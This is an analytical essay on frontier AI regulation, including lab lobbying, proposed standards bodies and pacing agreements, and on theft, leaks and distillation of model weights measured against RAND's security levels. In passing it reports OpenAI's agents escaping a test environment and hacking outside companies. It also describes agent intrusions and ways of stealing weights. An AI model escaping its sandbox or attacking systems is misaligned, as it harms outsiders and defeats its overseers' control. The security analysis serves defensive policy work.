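Some leading labs asked for licensing in 2023, and critics of licensing often accuse the labs of seeking regulation to shut out competitors. Most of the labs later opposed strict rules, which fits that accusation less well. By autumn 2026, three of them were planning to write safety standards themselves.

### Studies of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They mostly feared that rules would be too weak, unlike Howard, who feared rules so strict that only incumbents could comply.

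Fifteen of the 17 experts described companies setting the agenda, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's hold over academic research, and nine mentioned its management of information. These figures are the number of experts who named each channel, so they don't measure how far any company changed a law.

Older research on other industries did compare draft rules with final ones. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, examined over 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. An AI regulator might well do the same. That wouldn't necessarily help the leading labs, because chipmakers,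 hospitals, banks and publishers of open-weight models are businesses too, and they want different things.

A company's positions on particular proposals are better evidence of what it wants than its lobbying spending. American lobbying reports list the bills and topics a company discussed with officials, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI.

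### From licences to lighter rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. He wanted to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. Microsoft endorsed licensing for highly capable models the same month. Google instead told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, advised by a central technical agency, to a new "Department of AI".

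OpenAI had been less keen on strict rules in Europe, where it argued to EU officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. A company can consistently want licences for powerful future models and light rules for the ones it already sells, but that combination would also have suited OpenAI commercially.

By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for federal protection from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. It had also urged restrictions on Chinese models, naming DeepSeek as a danger. The request for restrictions is better evidence that OpenAI was trying to weaken rivals than the licensing proposal was, because OpenAI would have needed licences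 itself but would have lost nothing from a ban on DeepSeek. Its security concern could still be genuine.

State laws divided the labs. Under California's SB 1047, in 2024, developers would have had to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first refused to support it without amendments, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes the company as having "waffled". The amendments matter more than the change of position, because Anthropic had asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulatory division and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. A company that wanted a strong regulator to keep out competitors would be unlikely to request those changes. The governor vetoed the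 amended bill.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. It already published the kind of safety framework the law requires, so it would have to change little to comply. The same year, it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Google and Meta reportedly lobbied for the ban, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

Anthropic's demands grew in 2026. On 10 June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Anthropic can afford to comply with complicated rules but a ten-person start-up can't. That objection depends on where the rules' threshold is set, because a ten-person start-up doesn't normally train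 frontier models. Two days after Amodei's essay, the government used its export powers against Anthropic's own best models, so a company that invites the state to block models takes a real risk of being affected itself.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 24 July, 25 American companies and organisations published a letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the list. The letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models.

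The signers argued that open models strengthen security, speed up innovation and let users keep control of their technology. They wanted the United States to judge its position by how widely AI spreads through its industries rather than by a single frontier model. They also opposed a blanket ban on distillation, according to Lü Qian's (2026) Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai.

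Lü explains what many of the signers stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and planned to spend $26 billion over five years developing such models and the businesses around them. Meta's free models put pressure on the prices of its closed competitors. The investment firms a16z and Y Combinator back start-ups that can't afford to train a large model from scratch. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power for open models and doesn't want to depend on one supplier. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, adds that none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft resells OpenAI's through its cloud service.

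OpenAI and Anthropic, which were initially absent from the letter, also had commercial interests. Both had filed confidentially to sell shares, and investors would value them largely on closed models that customers pay to use. Lü took their silence as a defence of that business, but TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI soon signed too. OpenAI had published open-weight models in 2025, and the letter's warning against "premature restrictions" left signers free to support restrictions later.

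On 28 July, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had separately stated its opposition to such bans too. This is consistent with Amodei's June proposal, because a government could block only the few open models that failed a safety test. But requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would rule out open release even without a ban, so the conditions a company asks for are better evidence of its position on open release than its opinion of blanket bans.

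### Three arrangements in autumn 2026

By the end of September the labs had started or joined three new efforts to govern frontier AI. The efforts differ a good deal in what companies are expected to do.

| | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Coordinated pacing | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies would do | Follow common standards for testing, incident reports and audits | Admit outside evaluators, share safety standards and limit the rate of progress | Accept independent audits and run internal controls |
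| Who would enforce it | Undecided, with no government oversight planned | Evaluators would check compliance, but some limits need government support | Nobody, because the commitments are voluntary |
| Who has joined | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Anthropic, for the outside evaluators | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Who is outside | Meta and many open-weight developers, at least at first | Developers in authoritarian countries, until governments reach a global agreement | All other developers |

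The Standards Authority grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.

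The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA has powers that the labs' plan so far lacks. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody had yet set out the AI body's enforcement powers.

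The labs had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to a Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article by Li Jia that draws on The Information's reporting. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Three leading labs had asked for a government role and two other very large companies resisted it, so the industry had no single position to impose through regulatory capture.

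Li also reports that some in the industry worry the Authority could become a barrier to entry. A voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice if hospitals, insurers and government departments refuse to buy from a company without one. Competitors would then have to pass a test that the founders wrote. Meta and many open-weight developers would not undergo the first evaluations, but might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Membership rules remained undecided, as did whether the Authority would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's testing centre.

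### Agreeing to slow down

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. That month OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma because each might prefer that everyone slow down, but any lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

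*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if labs used it for safety research.

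In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A pause then could preserve its lead.

The design of the pause determines whether this would happen. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a measure of capability and a challenger's scores 80. If both may improve by at most 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind indefinitely. If nobody may go above 100, the challenger can catch up in the meantime. Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress, which sounds closer to the first design. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability, which is closer to the second design and much better for challengers. Under either design,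 a newcomer that couldn't afford the evaluators would need help to take part.

The second step also faces a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products seems to do that. A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court held that arguments that competition itself is dangerous should be made to Congress.

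An older case shows why enforcers are suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that their agreement to share research on pollution controls had become a conspiracy to delay installing them. The companies settled. Outsiders may likewise struggle to tell whether labs are delaying a model to make it safe or to protect sales of the current one.

Uncertainty about the law may also discourage useful cooperation. A *Lawfare* essay on safety cooperation argues that the possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies, and suggests that Congress create a safe harbour modelled on the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. A later *Lawfare* essay on coordinated pauses says the problem is most acute for such pauses.

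*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July to exempt labs that share threat information from antitrust law. The exemption is too narrow to let labs agree on how fast to develop AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

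Instead of agreeing privately to slow down, the labs can lawfully ask the government to impose a slowdown. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that railways did not break antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that hurt lorry companies. Officials would have to justify limits on AI development in public, and could apply them to companies that would never have joined a private agreement. They could also write the limits badly, or in the leading labs' favour. But excluded companies could challenge a public rule, whereas they might never see the terms of a private agreement.

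### "Morally binding" commitments

On 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls", including monitoring of what the companies' models can do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the companies can't be forced to comply.

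The White House obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could have good security without publishing the details, so the low score mainly shows that outsiders couldn't check how well the weights were protected.

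The 2026 commitments add auditors, who could reduce this problem if they publish their findings and the companies don't choose lenient auditors. The commitments look like a weak barrier to competitors, because a developer that hasn't signed can still train and sell a model, and breaking a moral promise carries no fine. They would matter more if the government began to favour signatories when it awarded contracts or early access.

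### Ball's alternative to a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) rejects a single government regulator without assuming that the labs want one. Ball, who later criticised the June export order, writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He expects officials to defer to companies that know more than they do, but he also worries that a central regulator would give teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens one place to lobby for restrictions. They might seek a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI's answers, for example. On this view, central control could protect established interests outside the AI industry, possibly at the labs' expense.

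Ball also has practical objections. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he thinks nobody can oversee frontier AI well without using AI. Congress may underfund the work. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls, which had bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. Companies might also hesitate to share sensitive information with an official who could use it against them.

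He would replace the single regulator with several private ones:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. An AI developer can choose one of these bodies, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
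4. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

The protection wouldn't cover harm from a lab's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes its test environment and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would still have been liable for an incident like the July hacking.

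Competition between the private bodies is supposed to keep costs down and encourage better methods of oversight. It could also encourage leniency, since developers choose who regulates them. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a negligent body's licence, every developer that body certified loses protection, which gives careful labs a reason to avoid lax regulators.

Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis is a warning about private certification. Companies that issued mortgage securities paid officially recognised agencies to rate those securities, and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed, yet the government didn't withdraw recognition from any of the three largest. A commission might be just as reluctant to act against a private body that certified most of the leading labs, because doing so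 would expose all of those labs to lawsuits.

The incentive Ball proposes may also favour large companies. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year. A lab that expects $50 million a year in misuse claims would pay for it, while a small developer that expects $1 million would go without it and risk a ruinous lawsuit. Ball hopes for a cheaper private body for start-ups, which would help. Either way, people harmed by misuse would get no compensation if their attacker had no money and the developer was protected. Ball suggests limiting the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

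He concedes that the private bodies would need to hire people from the labs, and suggests rules on shareholdings and board membership to keep the bodies independent. The planned Standards Authority adopts his idea of private standards but leaves out most of his safeguards, since the labs would found it themselves and it would have no government commission overseeing it and no rival bodies.

### What a company's support proves

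A company may support a rule to hurt its rivals, but also because it believes in the rule, already complies with it, or fears a worse one. Its support may therefore be only weak evidence that the rule would entrench it. Suppose, for example, that a proposed rule has an even chance of entrenching the leading labs, and that a leading lab would support 80 per cent of rules that entrench them and 60 per cent of rules that don't. The lab's support then raises the chance only from 50 to 57 per cent.

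Peltzman accepts that a rule can favour large firms and still do good. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers.

The details of what a company asks for would be better evidence. Suppose a lab lobbied for an expensive requirement that it already met and that safety experts thought did little good, then dropped its support when legislators offered to exempt smaller rivals. That would be strong evidence that the lab was trying to entrench itself, especially if internal documents showed that this was its motive. To show that the attempt worked, researchers would need to find that challengers covered by the rule raised less money, abandoned more models or lost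 more customers than similar challengers outside it.

The Standards Authority's founding documents should provide some of this evidence. They will show whether newcomers get a vote, how fees vary with a company's size, and whether a developer that fails a test can appeal to anyone other than its competitors.

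## Records of theft, leaks and copying of models

Howard's warning that licensing would reward thieves assumes that people can obtain models against their developers' wishes. People have tried to do so in four ways, with very different results.

| Route | What the taker gets | Can the developer undo it? | Best-known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights from outside | A full copy to run and alter | No | No confirmed case at a leading lab |
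| Leaking the weights from inside | The same full copy, often for everybody | No | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 |
| Unauthorised use of the service | Use of the model, within the limits on that account | Yes, by cutting off access | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Only partly, by blocking further requests | Anthropic's Claude, reported in February 2026 |

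Only stolen or leaked weights give lasting full access.

### Leaked weights

The research organisation RAND reported in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recalled. It cited reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

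The leaker gained no lead, because everyone else could get the model at the same time. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later. Hobbyists soon had small versions of LLaMA running on laptops, while companies that respected the licence had to wait until July, when Meta released Llama 2 on terms that allowed most commercial use. For about four and a half months, the restriction held back law-abiding firms more than anyone else, as Howard would expect, though LLaMA wasn't dangerous enough for this to matter much.

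The Mistral leak came in January 2024 from an employee of one of the company's early customers, who posted a version of an older model. A lab that gives out weights has to trust every recipient, and the risk adds up quickly. If each of *n* recipients has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 39 per cent for 50 recipients and 87 per cent for 200. This is a good reason to let partners use a model through a service, where a careless partner can lose access.

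### Insiders and stolen know-how

The best-documented theft by an insider was of confidential documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of them between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

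A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding evidence only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

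Ding seems to have gained little from the theft. His lawyer told the jury that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (closing arguments reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the evidence showed the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing against his conviction.

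The case is more worrying as evidence about detection. Ding copied files for 11 months, and prosecutors charged him 22 months after he began. If a disorganised thief could do that at Google, a careful one could probably do it at a younger company. But the files he took would have helped only someone who could also pay for chips and a data centre, and nobody could have used them to run Google's models.

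Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on lab security. On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's October report on the arrest says OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

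A rival that learned one of Anthropic's "compute multipliers" could train a comparable model with less computing power, without stealing Claude's weights. It would still need a lot of computing power, so stolen know-how mostly helps companies and governments that are already close to the frontier. Criminals would gain far more from a finished model than from know-how.

### How well the labs guard their weights

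For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights or help a thief reach them, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and military takeover. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined the security level (SL) needed to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
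| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
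| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The speed limit at SL4 works because model weights are large. Copying a one-terabyte model through a connection capped at one megabyte a second would take almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

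They disagreed even more about defending against states. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

Two newer assessments suggest the labs are still well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not a determined state. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which wouldn't meet even SL2. Both are estimates, because labs don't publish the details needed to settle the matter. Both could be right if a lab guards its newest model carefully and is lax with older or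 experimental ones.

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents hadn't reached any weights, source code or conversations, according to an eSecurity Planet article that month. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty scheme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

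According to Anthropic, the agents didn't get through the defences around the weights, and a lab at SL3 should be able to stop them there. The intrusion still matters for theft. Salary records and private messages could help somebody choose an employee to bribe or blackmail, and agents that work this fast make each attempt take less effort, so a smaller prize is enough to make theft worthwhile.

### Mythos Preview and resold access

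According to Tech Brew (2026), a group on the chat platform Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. The group reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

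Tech Brew pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the American agency responsible for defending civilian government networks. This is the closest real case to what Howard feared, because people who ignored the rules were using a model that could find serious software flaws while CISA, which followed the rules, was still waiting for it.

But the group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still end its access.

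The episode also weakens a common argument for hosted models, that the operator can see who is using them. Anthropic may have had the records it needed, but the access still worked when reporters learned of it. A contractor's account presumably looked legitimate. The reliability of an access list therefore depends on the checks on everyone who works for the listed organisations or the developer's own suppliers.

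Ordinary criminals have obtained models in easier ways. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop reported that month that the attackers relied on cheap open models or on illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

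Both sides can cite this evidence. The market in resold accounts exists because labs refuse some customers, so restriction creates business for people willing to break the rules. But attackers did not have to steal the open models, and an attacker who can download a good enough model has little reason to try to get a better one. If the labs had published their strongest weights, the same attackers would presumably have used those.

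### Distillation on an industrial scale

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, and Google had reported a rise in distillation attempts against its Gemini models over the year before its disclosure.

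The White House took up the complaint in a memo of 23 April. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory that named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies say these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using a grey market of resellers to get round the labs' geographic restrictions. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but do not claim that it ordered them.

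Billions of tokens is a small amount for AI training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

A small amount of the right material can still teach a model a great deal. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and showed that about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written with R1, made much smaller models far better at mathematics and programming. Sixteen million exchanges is twenty times that number. But the smaller models had already undergone expensive pre-training, so distillation is most useful to a developer that can already build a good model, and would do little for a criminal gang with a few machines.

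Chinese representatives have both denied the distillation campaigns and defended the method. The embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published in November 2026. They have a point about the method, which the American advisory itself calls legitimate and useful. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The American complaint is about distilling somebody else's model through false accounts and against the terms of service. That breaks a contract, but it is a different act from copying the weights.

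It is more certain that distillation happened than how much it helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy. In the November Reuters investigation, an unnamed US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a cofounder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason".

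The volumes don't show which claim is right. Finding out would require training the same model with and without American models' answers and comparing the results, which only the Chinese companies can do. The official's stronger claim suits a government that wants tighter controls, and the milder one suits the developers. The milder claim fits the engineering better, because the companies had to design and pre-train capable models before Claude's answers could improve them.

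There is also a dispute about whether the gains last. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the White House memo, argued that distilled abilities may not hold up as labs get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS (2026), a security think tank, argues that each generation of American models lets Chinese developers lock in further gains, just as AI begins to speed up AI research. Blocking distillation would cut off new answers but wouldn't remove what a model has already learned, so CNAS is right about past gains even if Kratsios turns out to be right about future ones.

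According to Fox News, Anthropic argues that a model built by large-scale distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. All six companies have published open-weight models, so some of what they took may now be available to anyone, with weaker safeguards than Claude had.

This gives defenders of access lists a fairly good argument, because a company can distil only a model it can query. While Mythos Preview was open to a few dozen organisations, a distiller would have had to go through one of them or break in. If a model is on general sale, a distiller can hide among millions of customers.

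### Has restriction made thieves powerful?

No known thief has gained the kind of power Howard described. Whoever leaked LLaMA gave up any advantage at once by making the model public. Ding went to prison and apparently never used the documents he took, and the Mythos group reportedly avoided attacking anyone. The six Chinese companies gained most, and they used what they gained to sell services and publish models. That has spread capability more widely, which is nearly the opposite of a small group hoarding it.

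DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax probably didn't have Claude's weights when they ran these campaigns, because running their own copy would have been cheaper and safer than querying Claude through 24,000 fake accounts. However, a Chinese intelligence service could have had the weights and chosen not to share them.

The timing only weakly supports Howard's other prediction, that tighter control leads to more attempts. Ding began copying in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone had seriously proposed licensing frontier models. The distillation campaigns go back to 2024, when the labs' models were on general sale in most countries, though not in China. OpenAI began blocking access from China that July, which may have pushed some developers towards resellers. The intrusion into Mythos Preview came on the first day of the restriction, and the two October incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic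 followed new limits introduced in the spring and summer.

Howard would expect more attempts in 2026, but attempts could have risen without any new restrictions, because the models had become more valuable, AI agents had made break-ins easier, and labs and governments were looking harder for copying. Cathedral was testing Anthropic's security and wasn't trying to steal its weights. The labs' own logs would be better evidence. If Anthropic published the number of attempts to reach each of its models each month, outsiders could see whether attempts on Mythos rose when it became restricted and fell when the public got Fable 5.

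Most of the evidence about attacks by states is missing from the public record. RAND reports that advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

If the public eventually hears about one theft of weights in ten, five thefts would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of all staying secret, and twenty would have a 12 per cent chance. The lack of a public case is therefore decent evidence against a large number of thefts, but only weak evidence against one or two.

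Public records are also more likely to reveal thefts by criminals than thefts by states. A criminal who stole weights would probably sell them, publish them or demand a ransom, and people would find out. A state could run its copy secretly and use it to look for flaws in other countries' software. This kind of theft is the hardest to rule out from public records, and also the most likely to produce the lasting advantage Howard feared.

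### Making theft harder

Defenders of control reply that weak security is a reason to regulate the labs. Strong security slows research, and a lab that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. A licence could require every frontier developer to reach the same level, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, so that none would fall behind because of its security. California's SB 53 already makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a minimum standard.

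Public money could also help. Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a national effort to reach the level that RAND considered impossible in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements, and aims for data centres that can resist the strongest states while keeping the researchers who use them productive.

Governments have also lost control of their own dangerous software. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a US National Security Agency tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The United States and Britain later linked the attackers to North Korea.

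Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The state had controlled this capability and kept it secret, and its theft hurt people who had never known they needed to defend against it. A national AI project would guard a much more useful capability.

Strong security creates problems for competition between labs and for oversight of their leaders. The measures at SL4 and SL5 are expensive and would burden newcomers most. RAND's list for SL4 also includes vetting investors and testing some employees' integrity, and several of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. A lab run that way would be harder to steal from, but fewer people would be in a position to notice if its leaders misused the model or trained it to be secretly loyal to them.

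The secure interfaces RAND suggested would ease this by letting hundreds of employees, and perhaps outside inspectors, run and study a model without being able to copy it. Shevlane proposed similar access for the public.

A government can restrict public access to a model in an evening, but RAND expects some of the strongest security measures to take years to put in place. Restricting access could therefore increase the incentive to steal models years before security improves.

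## Measurements: how long restricted models stay ahead

The effect of restricting a model depends largely on how soon the public can download an equally good one. If that takes years, insiders can build a commanding position and a thief who gets the weights has a long advantage, but defenders also have years to repair their software. If it takes weeks, the restriction does little harm or good. Most recent measurements put the lag between three and ten months.

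### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

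The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. If a new open model came out every 100 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114. Reports that open models are two months behind therefore tend to describe the gap at its narrowest.

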